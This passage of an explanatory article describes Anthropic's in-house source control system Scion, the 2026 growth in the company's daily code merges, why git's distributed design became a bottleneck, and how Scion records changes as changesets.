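# Scion, Anthropic's in-house source control system, and the growth of its code output in 2026

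## What Anthropic reported in October 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Scion is a source control system that Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, built in 2026 for its own engineers and AI agents. Agents are models that use tools to carry out multi-step work, such as writing and submitting code. Source control, or version control, software records every change to a body of code and lets many authors combine their work. Most of the software industry uses git, a free program that dates from 2005. Anthropic also used git until Scion replaced it.

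Anthropic (2026) described the switch to Scion in an engineering post, *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, on 13 October, and two days later added more detail on the earlier projects behind Scion's techniques. The post's three main claims are that the company went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 by September, roughly twelve times as many; that it moved its main body of code from git to Scion in five months; and that seven people did the work. Anthropic credits the same seven with a code review tool, Antique, and about half a dozen related systems, in a passage that the software engineer Newman (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic's Scion*.

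These are all Anthropic's own figures, and "twelvefold" compares an average for May with what looks closer to a best day in September. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduced the company's chart, on which the daily count is about 17,000 in early September and peaks at 30,401 on 9 September. Growth over the four months is still very fast, whichever September day is used.

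Anthropic says that writing code no longer limits how fast it can build things. Claude does most of the writing, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude's share of the company's merged code was more than 80% as of May 2026. The limit is now the systems around the code, which engineers designed for the pace of human programmers. This matters for AI safety because code output is one of the few public signs of how much of a leading lab's work AI already does, and AI that speeds up AI research leaves less time to find the faults in each new model. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quoted a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met that definition, based on what it expected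 of future models.

### One change, from edit to deployment

The easiest way to learn the terms is to follow one small change. Suppose a program waits 30 seconds for a reply from another server before giving up, and someone wants it to wait 60. The number is on one line of one file.

That file belongs to a repository, which is a set of files together with the record of their earlier versions. Google, in the version control chapter of its book on software engineering, compares this with an ordinary file system. A file system takes a filename and returns the file's contents. Version control takes more inputs:

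VCS(filename, time, branch) → contents

So an engineer can retrieve the file exactly as it was last March, or as it is in a colleague's unfinished version. Anthropic keeps its code in a monorepo, a single repository for most or all of a company's code. Google does the same, with roughly 50,000 engineers sharing one. If hundreds of programs in a monorepo use the same networking code, they all use the same version, and nobody has to work out which repository holds the current one. The drawback is that the repository grows with the whole company.

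To make the edit, the author (a person or an agent) needs a checkout, which is a working copy of the code at one version. Test jobs need checkouts too, because they have to fetch the code before they can test it. In a post about its source control tool Sapling, Meta (2022) lists serving code to build and test systems among the main jobs of source control. At a company with a lot of automated testing, people may account for only a small part of the demand for checkouts.

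The author then starts a branch, a separate line of work where a half-finished edit doesn't affect anyone else's work. There, the author changes 30 to 60 and makes a commit. A commit is a saved version with a short message explaining it and a link to the version before, and the chain of commits is the repository's history. If the manual also gives the figure of 30 seconds, the author can correct it in the same commit, and the system will record both edits or neither. CVS, a popular system of the 1990s, lacked this guarantee, and Google notes that CVS users could end up with corrupted files and lost changes.

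So far nobody else's code has changed. To get the new number into the main branch, the shared version that everyone builds on, the author opens a pull request. This is a proposal that shows the lines removed and added, and lets others comment on the change and approve it. A reviewer might ask whether a 60-second wait will tie up too many connections at busy times. The reviewer can be a person or an AI. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has run AI reviewers on tens of thousands of its own merge requests (another name for pull requests). They approve clean code, flag bugs and block a merge if they find a serious fault.

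Continuous integration, or CI, is the automated building and testing of code changes, and it usually runs alongside the review. A machine checks out the code with the edit in it, builds the program and runs the tests. Here one old test may well fail, because it checks that the program gives up after 30 seconds. The author corrects the test and commits again, and CI starts over.

The next step is the merge, which adds the finished change to the main branch. Other people have merged their own work in the meantime, so the software cannot just copy the author's files over the shared ones. Git finds the last version that the author's copy and the main branch have in common, and compares each of them with it. If only the author has changed the line, git uses 60. If a colleague has changed the same line to 20, git reports a conflict and someone has to choose between the two values.

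This comparison misses some clashes. Suppose the colleague has merged a rule, in a different file, that cancels the whole job after 45 seconds. No lines overlap, so git combines the two edits without a warning, and the 60-second wait can never finish. Only a test of the combined code would reveal the problem. The risk rises with the rate of merging, because more changes reach the main branch before any one set of tests finishes. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026), hundreds or even thousands of changes can merge at Anthropic while tests are still running, and the company now relies more on tests that run after the merge.

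The last step is deployment, when the merged code goes into service and the program starts waiting for 60 seconds. Some organisations deploy many times a day, while others release a month of merges at once.

Anthropic's headline number counts only the merge step in this sequence. Changing 30 to 60 adds one to the day's total, and so does a new feature of several thousand lines. A change that someone reverses the next morning still counts, and the reversal normally counts as another change.

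### Why git keeps a full copy everywhere

Source control systems differ in where they keep the history. The earliest ones, in the 1970s and 1980s, locked files so that only one person could edit each file at a time. CVS and its successor Subversion let people edit at the same time but kept a single repository on a central server. Programmers had the current files on their own computers but had to contact the server for almost everything else, including saving a change.

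Git is one of a group of systems from the mid-2000s that dropped the technical requirement for a central server. Copying, or cloning, a git repository normally includes the full history as well as the files, and the clone is itself a repository. Google sums up the difference between centralized systems and ones like git with the question "Where can you commit?" In a centralized system you commit to the server, while in git you can commit to any clone.

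The owner of a full clone can compare two versions of a file, find out who last changed each line, go back to any earlier state and commit new work without a network connection. Merging also works offline, because git needs the last version that two lines of work share, and a full clone already contains it. The tutorial *Git fundamentals* has beginners confirm that git works offline by disconnecting from the network and printing the project's log. Full clones also serve as backups, because the history survives on other machines if a server disappears.

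The design suited the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Linus Torvalds wrote git for that project to replace BitKeeper, an earlier distributed system. Cursor's *git at any scale* describes kernel development as extremely decentralized, with different maintainers in charge of different subsystems. They have no common employer whose server could hold a single authoritative copy. With git, a maintainer can gather, merge and test contributions on a laptop, then pass the result upward. Google's chapter adds that several authoritative copies can coexist. An engineer at Red Hat, which distributes its own version of Linux, can treat Red Hat's repository as the reference while Torvalds uses his own, as long as everyone knows where to send a change. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Git* argues that large projects in general benefit in a related way, because a team spread over many places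 can work without a constant connection and without slowing down.

Most companies do not work like that, because they need one agreed version of the code. Git doesn't mark any clone as the official one, so companies choose one repository and one branch as the reference by policy, and a change is finished when it is merged there. In practice, they run a distributed system as if it were centralized. Cursor, which sells coding tools and so has an interest in the question, argues that git's distributed design has become more of a hindrance than a help. Google reached much the same view about its own code before AI agents were a factor. Each of its engineers uses a shrinking fraction of a growing codebase, so sending everyone all of it would be "almost entirely waste". Google therefore runs its own centralized system, Piper.

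Anthropic has now made the same choice. TechSpot reports that Scion runs commits, merges and searches through a file's history on the server, while the user's machine tracks local edits and keeps a limited store of files. Users can no longer work offline as they could with git. When readers of the forum Hacker News asked about this, a Scion engineer replied, in a comment Willison quotes, that offline work was not important because Claude is by far the heaviest user and is necessarily online. Willison thought Scion sounded like a reinvention of Subversion's approach. A slow or broken server now holds up every person and agent at once, whereas a git user could have kept working alone for a while.

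### Git, GitHub, Scion and Antique

Git and GitHub are different products, though people often confuse them by calling Scion Anthropic's replacement for GitHub. Git is the program that records versions and merges them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a service that hosts git repositories and adds pull requests, lists of open issues, and control over who may read or change the code, all of which teams need. Git works without GitHub, and many companies keep their repositories with a rival such as GitLab.

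Scion replaces git. It records changes, keeps the history and performs merges, but by a different method. Antique replaces pull requests, holding each proposed change for review before it merges. The two systems could be adopted separately, and the chart that Willison reproduced tracks Antique's adoption on its own. Change requests in Antique first appear in late May 2026, outnumber pull requests by mid-June, and have almost entirely replaced them a month later. Another in-house system handles access control, which hosting services also provide.

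The confusion is understandable, because Scion also does the hosting part of GitHub's work. Git's program and host can come from different suppliers, but a centralized system like Scion has no usable repository without its server. Scion, Antique and the access system together come fairly close to "a replacement for git and for most of GitHub". The shorter phrase better describes a project at OpenAI, which The Information reported was developing an internal alternative to GitHub after a series of outages at GitHub.

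## How fast code output grew at Anthropic, 2025 to September 2026

Anthropic had published figures on its engineers' output for almost a year before the Scion post and changed the measure nearly every time. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a staff study that Anthropic (2025) released in December, contains detailed early figures. The researchers surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them at length, and examined usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The best models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

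Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. One in seven put the gain above 100%. These are self-estimates, which can be far off. In an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, according to METR researcher Kwa (2026). The Anthropic study cites the same experiment as a caveat. It also recruited participants through internal channels and direct outreach, which may have drawn in more enthusiastic users.

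Merged pull requests per engineer per day, which the study measured by count rather than by opinion, rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. That seemed large in 2025, but in the summer of 2026 the company's total merge count grew by about the same percentage every four weeks.

Respondents to the study also said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as documentation, tests, dashboards and small tools, would not have been done otherwise. Most Claude-assisted work still needed close supervision, and more than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Claude Code typically took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from 10 six months earlier.

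### The share and volume of code written by Claude

Claude's share of the code has been harder to establish. In autumn 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of code within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant all the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the exchange and concluded that the figure was roughly right for some teams but wrong for the company as a whole.

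A few months later, Anthropic put the share of code written "with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% across teams, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026). That share could include a good deal of code typed by people. The May 2026 figure of more than 80% is stricter because it covers merged code that Claude authored. According to Anthropic, the equivalent share was in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025.

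Claude's share went from almost nothing to most of the code in about 15 months. From 80%, it can rise by at most a quarter, to 100%, so any large growth after May 2026 has to be in the volume of code.

Before Anthropic published the merge counts, its main measure of volume was lines of code merged per person per day. That number was flat from 2021 to 2024. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

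The line count overstates the gain partly to the extent that Claude's code is wordy. In METR's experiment, ten programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing by that estimate, which Kwa calls "sketchy", reduces an eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that the correction should be much larger than twofold. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier than older ones, so wordiness explains little of the rise from 2.5 to 8 times.

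The average also depends on who counts as an active contributor, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has authored a change in the past twelve months. If salespeople start submitting occasional fixes, they lower the average unless they write as much as the engineers do. Kwa thinks a shrinking pool of contributors, which would raise the average, is possible but unlikely.

By July 2026, some changes began without an engineer opening a session. Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works inside the chat program Slack. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that it merges 65% of product engineering pull requests, a figure she said covered only her own team, not all of Anthropic. A user can tell Claude Tag to watch a channel for bug reports for as long as the channel exists, propose a fix for each one and notify the engineer who last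 worked on that code. The number of proposed changes then depends much more on how many bugs people report than on how many engineers have time to start on them.

### The merge record for 2026

The merge chart shows how many changes entered the monorepo each day. As Willison describes it, a typical weekday in January had around 1,000 merges, and the number rose slowly to about 3,000 in late May. It reached 6,000 to 8,000 by mid-July and passed 10,000 by mid-August. It then rose to 17,000 in early September and peaked at 30,401 on September 9.

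According to gu-log, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, was already shipping 20 to 27 pull requests a day in early 2026, all written by Claude. That was 2 or 3% of the monorepo's daily total at the time.

Two dips in the chart suggest that Anthropic's agents still depended heavily on people. Merges fall at weekends, which surprised Newman because agents can work every day. Merges also drop below 1,000 a day, from a weekday level of several thousand, during a stretch at the end of July marked "Quiet week". If staff were on holiday that week, more than four-fifths of the merging stopped when people stopped working. The weekend pattern is better evidence, though, because a freeze on merging could also explain the July dip.

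### Whether the growth was exponential

People often call growth like this exponential when they mean that it is fast. Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its doubling time stays constant. For a count that goes from N₁ to N₂ over a time t, the doubling time is:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁)

From early January to late May, merges tripled in about 4.7 months, so T is 4.7 × 0.69 / 1.10, or about three months. On Anthropic's headline figures they then grew twelvefold in about four months, and T is 4 × 0.69 / 2.48, or a little over one month. The same sum for shorter stretches gives the following, with all the inputs read off a chart and therefore rough:

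| Period in 2026 | Merges per weekday | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January to late May | 1,000 to 3,000 | 3× | about 3 months |
| Late May to mid-July | 3,000 to 6,000–8,000 | 2–2.7× | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Mid-July to mid-August | 6,000–8,000 to 10,000 | 1.3–1.7× | 6 to 14 weeks |
| Mid-August to early September | 10,000 to 17,000 | 1.7× | 3 to 4 weeks |

Merges did not grow at a constant exponential rate. If they had kept doubling every three months after May, there would have been about 6,500 a day in early September, but there were 17,000. Growth sped up overall, though it seems to have slowed around the quiet week first.

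Lines of code per person provide some support for the slower pace of the spring. They rose from 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, a doubling time of a little over three months. The match is loose because the merge count also includes growth in staff. Anthropic's series for lines of code ends in that second quarter, before the steep growth in merges, so it can't be used to check the summer.

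### A May average against a September peak

Anthropic's wording suggests that its headline may compare a May average with a September peak. The company says it "averaged" the May figure, which presumably includes weekends, but mentions no average for September. The only September day known to have passed 30,000 was a Wednesday, and days earlier the level had been little more than half that.

It is fairer to compare one weekday with another. The count rose from about 3,000 in late May to about 17,000 in early September, an increase of just under sixfold, with a doubling time of five or six weeks. The increase from the late-May weekday to the September peak was tenfold. Anthropic gives the same multiple later in the post, in a passage Newman quotes, saying that the volume of code merged per day "increased by 10x" during the project. The growth was therefore somewhere between sixfold and twelvefold,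 depending on the days compared.

The chart shows that Anthropic merged more than 30,000 changes on at least one day, and that growth was much faster than in the spring even by the least favorable comparison. It is much weaker evidence that 30,000 a day was normal. For September to average 30,000, the days after the 9th would have had to average more than 35,000, including weekends. If the data run to the end of the month, that didn't happen, because no day exceeded the 9th. If they stop soon after the peak, ordinary weekdays in late September may well have been above 30,000, and Anthropic's sentence would fairly describe the end of the month.

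The chart also doesn't show why the count nearly doubled within days. A few very large automated jobs could have caused the increase. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's later research on its own workforce, describes fleets of agents that fill in missing tests and translate whole codebases. Such work can come in bursts. A single day at 30,401 could be a burst or a new normal level, and a monthly average would show which.

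### What caused the growth

Hiring is the easiest cause to measure, and it explains only a small part of the growth. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figure from the company's registration filing. Dominguez reports that the company tripled in size in a year. At a steady pace, it would have grown to about 1.4 times its size in four months, while merges rose sixfold or even twelvefold, so most of the growth was in merges per person.

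Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, also found that the company produced more code per person as agents spread through it. Dominguez gives their figure for commits per engineer as 5.1 times the December 2025 level. If that figure is for August, as the study's main figures on agent hours are, and the number of engineers grew in step with the company, total commits would have risen about tenfold since December. The merge chart shows roughly the same rise from January to mid-August. Commits and merges are different things, so the two estimates didn't have to agree this closely, though both sets of data are Anthropic's. Dominguez trusts the commit figure less than any other number in the study.

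Those engineers had more agents. Across all kinds of session, agents' working hours overtook employees' in March 2026. Counting only the interactive sessions that employees direct, Wilmers and colleagues put the ratio of agent hours to employee hours at 6 to 1 by August, and Dominguez adds that it was 19 to 1 in the research organisations. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who kept their old tools, month by month, and output jumped after adoption. Because engineers choose whether to adopt agents, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it is stronger than the fact that agent use and output rose together. Engineers also removed or reverted the agents' code at the same rate as handwritten code from the same month and directory, which counts against the idea that the extra merges were mostly mistakes and their reversals.

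Saying "more agents" only moves the question back a step, to why the company could suddenly use so many. Willison guesses that stronger models were a key factor, in particular the Fable and Mythos class. Willison had Claude add Anthropic's public release dates to the merge chart:

- Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February
- Mythos Preview on 7 April and Opus 4.7 on 16 April
- Opus 4.8 on 28 May
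- Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June
- Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July
- Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September

The timing fits fairly well, with growth picking up around the release of Fable 5 and again after Opus 5. But with nine releases in eight months, almost any change in the slope would fall within a few weeks of one, and Anthropic's staff get models before the public does. Kwa associates the first-quarter jump in lines of code with Mythos Preview, which was not public until April. Merges rose only slowly that quarter.

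More direct evidence that the models got better at the work comes from Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks inside the company. Anthropic says it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, with another copy of Claude as the judge. An engineer who has to rescue one session in four, rather than three in four, can run more sessions at once and hand over jobs that nobody would otherwise have started. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a single class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If each fix was a separate merge, the job equals about a third of a day's merges in May.

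Anthropic itself attributes more of the growth to tooling. In the Scion post, it calls the latent demand for merging code "practically infinite" and says that each bottleneck it removes leads at once to more code. The company is describing the benefits of its own project, but the claim is plausible and fits the steep growth after the new review tool had taken over. If the old tools were holding merges down in May, then May is an artificially low starting point for the headline figure, and some of the summer's growth came from work that agents could already have done. But faster tools would have made little difference if agents had had nothing ready to merge, so the tooling explanation also depends on the stronger models.

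The last possible explanation is that the chart switched from counting pull requests to counting Antique's change requests just as growth sped up. An agent that renames a function used in 200 files can submit one change covering all of them or 200 changes of one file each, so the same work can count as 1 merge or 200. If Antique made small changes easier to submit, the count would rise even if the amount of code did not. Anthropic's post also mentions "novel ways of managing and landing large amounts of reviewed code" from the same months, which could change how authors divide up their work.

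This can't explain all of the growth, because almost every merge was already an Antique change request by mid-July, and weekday counts still more than doubled by early September. The switch can account for, at most, the rise from 3,000 to 6,000 or 8,000. Authors may have kept splitting their work into smaller changes after that, but only the monthly average size of a change would show whether they did. Without that figure, stronger models working through faster tools are the most likely main cause. Staff growth probably added a little, and the change of unit added an unknown amount.

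The Scion post's latest merge count is for September. Anthropic wrote in October that it did not expect growth to slow "anytime soon". If merges kept growing twelvefold every four months, they would reach 360,000 a day by January 2027, or nearly 70 for each person the company employed in September, and over four million a day by May.

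## Why git became a bottleneck in spring 2026

Each code change at Anthropic triggers many automated jobs, and every job needs its own copy of the code. With git, those copies were large and slow to make. Anthropic puts the history of its main branch at almost 100 GB and a working copy at over 25 GB, even compressed. CI alone makes about 25 million checkouts a day, or nearly 300 a second. Engineers' machines, research jobs and the sandboxes (isolated workspaces) where agents run add more.

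Twenty-five million checkouts is about 800 for every merge on the busiest day in September. The ratio is so high partly because CI systems usually split the tests for one change across many machines, and rerun them whenever the author revises the change. They also test changes that never merge.

The repository is big, but the harder problem for git was copying it millions of times a day while thousands of merges kept changing it. Size alone doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up on git, since people have used it for bigger repositories. Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, gives over 4 GB for the Linux kernel and over 20 GB for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, which can take an hour to clone in full. Microsoft has a 300 GB git repository, though it needed "significant changes and extensions" to git, according to the essay *Pondering a Monorepo Version Control System*.

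### The sum behind 600 petabytes a day

Anthropic says that its CI checkouts, "fetched naively", would produce over 600 petabytes of git traffic a day. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the sum is:

25 GB × 25,000,000 checkouts = 625,000,000 GB = 625 PB a day

That is more than 7,000 GB every second. TechSpot notes that this traffic never occurred. CI would need that much only if every job downloaded all the current files from scratch. Full clones would be even more wasteful because they include the history. If every job made one, at about 100 GB each, the total would be about 2,500 PB a day.

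Anthropic gave these figures in October, in the present tense, so they also describe the autumn better than the spring. It must have begun its five-month move from git by mid-May, when there were only 2,500 to 3,000 merges a day. If checkouts grew in step with merges, CI was then making two to four million checkouts a day. By the same calculation, that comes to roughly 50 to 110 PB, a fraction of the load Anthropic now quotes.

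### What a git server does for each copy

Network traffic is only part of the load on a git server, which usually also has to put together a new file for each request. Thompson and Esponda explain this process at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, in *20× the CI traffic without getting slower*. Git stores the contents of each file in an object called a blob and the list of what is in each directory in an object called a tree. Each commit points to the tree for the top directory. Git keeps these objects in large packfiles and saves space by storing many of them as differences from other objects.

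When a machine requests code, it and the server first determine which objects the machine lacks. The server then finds them in its packfiles, decompresses and recompresses some of them, and builds a new packfile to send. At Datadog, a single fetch from a large monorepo could take several seconds of server processor time, and at peak hundreds of jobs were fetching at once. A shallow clone, which leaves out the history, took about 75 seconds and kept a processor core busy for most of that time. If each of Anthropic's 25 million checkouts used as much processor time, they would keep around 20,000 cores busy continuously. Anthropic's checkouts took minutes under git, according to a passage that Newman quotes.

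Ordinary web caching doesn't solve this, because the right packfile depends on what the machine already has. Datadog also tried bigger servers, more servers, and separate servers for different repositories. Each change helped for a week or two, and then CI slowed down or failed again.

### What the standard remedies save

Anthropic tried all the usual ways to make git handle a large monorepo. The simplest is the shallow clone, which leaves out the history. A job that only builds and tests the code rarely needs the history, and at Anthropic omitting it cuts the download from about 100 GB to about 25 GB. The 625 PB total already assumes the 25 GB download, and a shallow clone can't reduce that further because it still includes every current file. A job that does need history, for example to find the last version that two branches share, has to fetch it from the server.

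A sparse checkout puts only chosen directories on disk. GitHub's *The Story of Scalar* (2022) describes "cone mode", which restricts the choice to whole directories so that git can work out faster which files to include. In a prototype, the command that lists local edits took three or four seconds, about as long as it usually took in a virtual file system Microsoft had built for git.

On its own, a sparse checkout saves disk space and local work but doesn't reduce downloading, because git still fetches the files left out of the checkout. Someone also has to know in advance which directories a job will need, which is hard in a monorepo because even a small program can depend on shared code from many places.

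Git can also reduce the download by leaving objects on the server and fetching them only when a command needs them. Git calls such a server a promisor remote because it is expected to supply the missing objects later. A blobless clone downloads every commit and tree at the start, and file contents on demand. GitHub's *Get up to speed with partial clone and shallow clone* (2020) recommends it for developers and for build machines that do several builds. A treeless clone downloads only the commits at the start, which suits a machine that does one build but needs the history.

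These clones move much of the work from the start of a job to the middle. A test that opens thousands of files may have to stop repeatedly while the server sends more. Finding a file can also take several round trips, because git has to read one tree before it can request the next object. Cursor says many attempts to spread git's objects across a network database failed because of this same chain of lookups.

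Blobless clones also grow with the number of merges. Editing one file five directories down creates one new blob and six new trees, one for each directory on the path and one for the root. Thirty thousand such edits a day add 180,000 trees, and a new blobless clone has to download all of them.

Anthropic also kept snapshots of the repository, known as seeds, in blob storage, a kind of cloud storage for large files (unrelated to git's blobs). A new machine downloaded a recent snapshot, then fetched only later changes from a git server. Blob storage can send the same file to any number of machines without building packfiles, so the snapshots greatly reduced the load on the git servers. They reduced network traffic less, because every new machine still had to download a whole snapshot.

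### Several hundred mirrors

A mirror is an extra server that keeps a copy of the repository and handles read requests in place of the main server. At the peak, Anthropic ran several hundred of them. If 300 mirrors had shared 25 million checkouts a day, each would have handled about one a second. At 25 GB per checkout, each mirror would have had to send nearly 200 gigabits a second continuously, more than most servers' network connections can carry. The mirrors could therefore work only if the other remedies made most downloads much smaller.

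Anthropic says these workarounds bought time but became harder to operate as merges increased. The effect is easy to work out for an hourly snapshot and, as an example, 300 mirrors:

| | 2,500 merges a day (May) | 30,000 merges a day (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between merges | 35 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Merges missing from an hour-old snapshot | about 100 | 1,250 |
| Updates a day across 300 mirrors | 750,000 | 9 million |

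To keep its snapshots no more than 100 merges behind, a team needs a new one about every hour at the May rate and every five minutes at the September rate. Each time, it has to package and upload tens of gigabytes. If it makes fewer snapshots, every job has to fetch more from the git servers, so the snapshots save less work.

Mirrors have a worse problem, because each one must copy every merge. More merges also mean more tests and checkouts, which require more mirrors. If the number of mirrors grows in proportion to merges, the number of updates grows with the square of merges, so ten times the merges means a hundred times the updates. Thompson and Esponda describe the same problem at Datadog, where the old system copied every change to every server. Each server Datadog added to handle reads also increased the copying, and sometimes made things worse.

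A mirror can collect several merges in one update, but then it falls behind. Cursor gives the example of a test run spread over a hundred machines, three of which can't find the commit they're supposed to test. The jobs on those three machines fail even if the code is fine.

The alternative is to keep the copies synchronized, as GitHub has done since about 2013 with a system called Spokes. Spokes accepts a change only after a majority of the servers that hold the repository have confirmed it. According to Cursor, each step takes as long as the slowest server needs, so the system can accept fewer changes per second as copies are added. Datadog's old servers took several seconds to synchronize. With a merge every three seconds, a mirror that slow would nearly always be out of date.

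### Whether git could have gone further

Other companies have kept git working under heavy loads, which raises the question of whether Anthropic gave up on it too soon. Databricks, a data and AI company, still uses git for a monorepo whose main-branch history is 20 to 50 GB, depending on compression. One of its source control engineers, typesanitizer, describes maintaining thousands of checkouts of the monorepo in *An outsider’s perspective on Scion and Mononoke* (Mononoke is Meta's source control server). The work includes enforcing the same git settings on all development machines, finding the causes of slowdowns, and stopping agents from changing repositories in ways that make git extremely slow.

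Git can serve a repository perhaps a fifth to a half the size of Anthropic's, whose users include agents, if engineers keep maintaining it. But the same engineer calls git a "hard-to-operate database", and Databricks is exploring other options. Maintaining thousands of existing checkouts is also a different task from creating 25 million a day.

Datadog's experience is better evidence that Anthropic could have stretched git further. Two engineers used Claude Code to build a new mirror system, gitretriever, that accepts a change without first making all the copies agree. A few mirrors collect changes from GitHub and pass finished packfiles to a larger group of servers, which install them without repeating the work. About half the requests that need a packfile get one that was already built. Synchronization time fell from several seconds to a few hundred milliseconds. Traffic grew about twentyfold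 in four months, while the median response time stayed around 40 milliseconds.

Datadog's Gitretriever now handles over 100 million requests a week, or about 14 million a day, compared with Anthropic's 25 million checkouts. In its first four months it served over a billion requests and hundreds of terabytes of data. That averages less than a megabyte per request, so most of the requests must be tiny. A full working copy at Anthropic is about 25 GB, more than 25,000 times that average. Datadog has shown that a company can keep git mirrors up to date under fast-growing traffic, but it hasn't had to deliver copies anywhere near that large to millions of new machines a day.

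Companies that host git repositories are also rebuilding their storage. Cursor's new system records each change in cloud storage and treats the copies on its servers as disposable. GitLab's *Scaling Git* proposes a similar split between permanent storage and the servers that run git. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) presents a design that lets thousands of agents submit changes to one repository at once. GitHub published it in November, after Anthropic had left git. Better storage on the server also doesn't remove all of the overhead, because standard git programs still need their data in packfiles.

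Some of the largest savings come from not making a local copy. Uber's *gitfarm as a service* reports that cloning the company's Go monorepo takes about 15 minutes and over 40 GB of disk. Uber's automated services used to keep their own full checkouts even for small jobs such as reading a few files.

Datadog noticed the same waste. Outside CI, most of its programs needed only a single file, a list of changed files or the latest version number of a branch. They can now get this from a server in milliseconds, instead of waiting 75 seconds for a clone. Datadog still stores its code in git, but these programs use it as a central database.

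Anthropic says it decided to leave git because it had already used the standard workarounds and git's support for offline work was making it harder to grow. Claude, the main user, was always online, so Anthropic also had little reason to put a full copy of the repository on every machine.

Anthropic could probably have kept git for longer with a mirror system like Datadog's. But it would still have had to build and run its own servers, and it expected merges to keep rising, so it made sense to put that effort into a system that sends each job only the files it needs.

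## How Scion stores and serves code

Scion records each change as a changeset, which lists only the files that the author changed. Its equivalent in git, the commit, points to a complete listing of the repository at one moment. Recording and merging a changeset takes little work, but Scion has to work out separately what the whole repository looks like.

Anthropic describes a changeset as an entry in a write-ahead log, in a passage reproduced in *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke* (sunshowers, 2026). Rain Paharia, who writes the blog sunshowers, led the design of the model's forerunner at Meta. The term "write-ahead log" comes from databases, which add each change to the end of a log before updating their tables and can rebuild the tables from that log after a crash.

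A changeset holds most of what a git commit holds, including a link to its parent, the previous version. It also lists the files that differ from the parent. A changeset that merges two lines of work has two parents, and its list is relative to the first. For each listed file, the changeset gives the address of the new contents, which Scion compresses and keeps in blob storage.

The address is a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. Scion therefore needs to store identical contents only once, and the contents at a given address never change.

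### Editing three files out of a million

For example, a repository might hold a million files in 100 top-level folders, each containing 100 subfolders of 100 files. An agent edits three files, each in a different top-level folder.

Git stores the new contents of the three files. It also writes a new listing for each file's subfolder, because the listing includes the file's hash. The new listing has a new hash, so the top-level folder above the subfolder needs a new listing too, and so does the root. Git writes seven listings in all, and the commit points to the root's listing.

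| Written for the edit | Git | Scion |
|---|---|---|
| New file contents | 3 | 3 |
| New folder listings | 7, with 700 entries | none yet |
| Record of the change | 1 commit, pointing to the root listing | 1 changeset, with 3 entries |

Only nine of git's 700 entries changed, and git copies the other 691. At about 40 bytes an entry, the listings take 28 kilobytes before compression. Scion's three entries might take 300 bytes.

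Git doesn't copy the million files for each commit either, although TechSpot describes Scion's advantage as using resources in proportion to the change rather than the whole repository. And 28 kilobytes is very little for one commit. The saving matters more when many changes are being merged at once. Suppose someone else's change, to a file in a fourth folder, reaches the main branch first. The agent's root listing is now out of date, and git has to build another one before it can add the agent's change. Scion can keep the same three entries and only needs to record a new parent.

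Git also normally makes commits from a working copy, and it keeps a list of every file it tracks there, a million in this example. Sparse checkouts can shorten that list. With Scion, a program can commit without a working copy.

The changeset format is worse than git's for some edits. If someone renames a top-level folder that holds 10,000 files, git needs only a new root listing, because nothing inside the folder has changed. A changeset lists every changed file, so it has to include 10,000 removals and 10,000 additions. The work Scion has to do grows with the number of files in a change, even when the edit is simple.

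### Computing the rest from the log

A server can't handle many ordinary requests using a single changeset. To list the files in a folder, a server that had only the log would have to read backward until it found the latest entry for every file, possibly to the start of the repository. To compare two versions, it would have to read every changeset between them.

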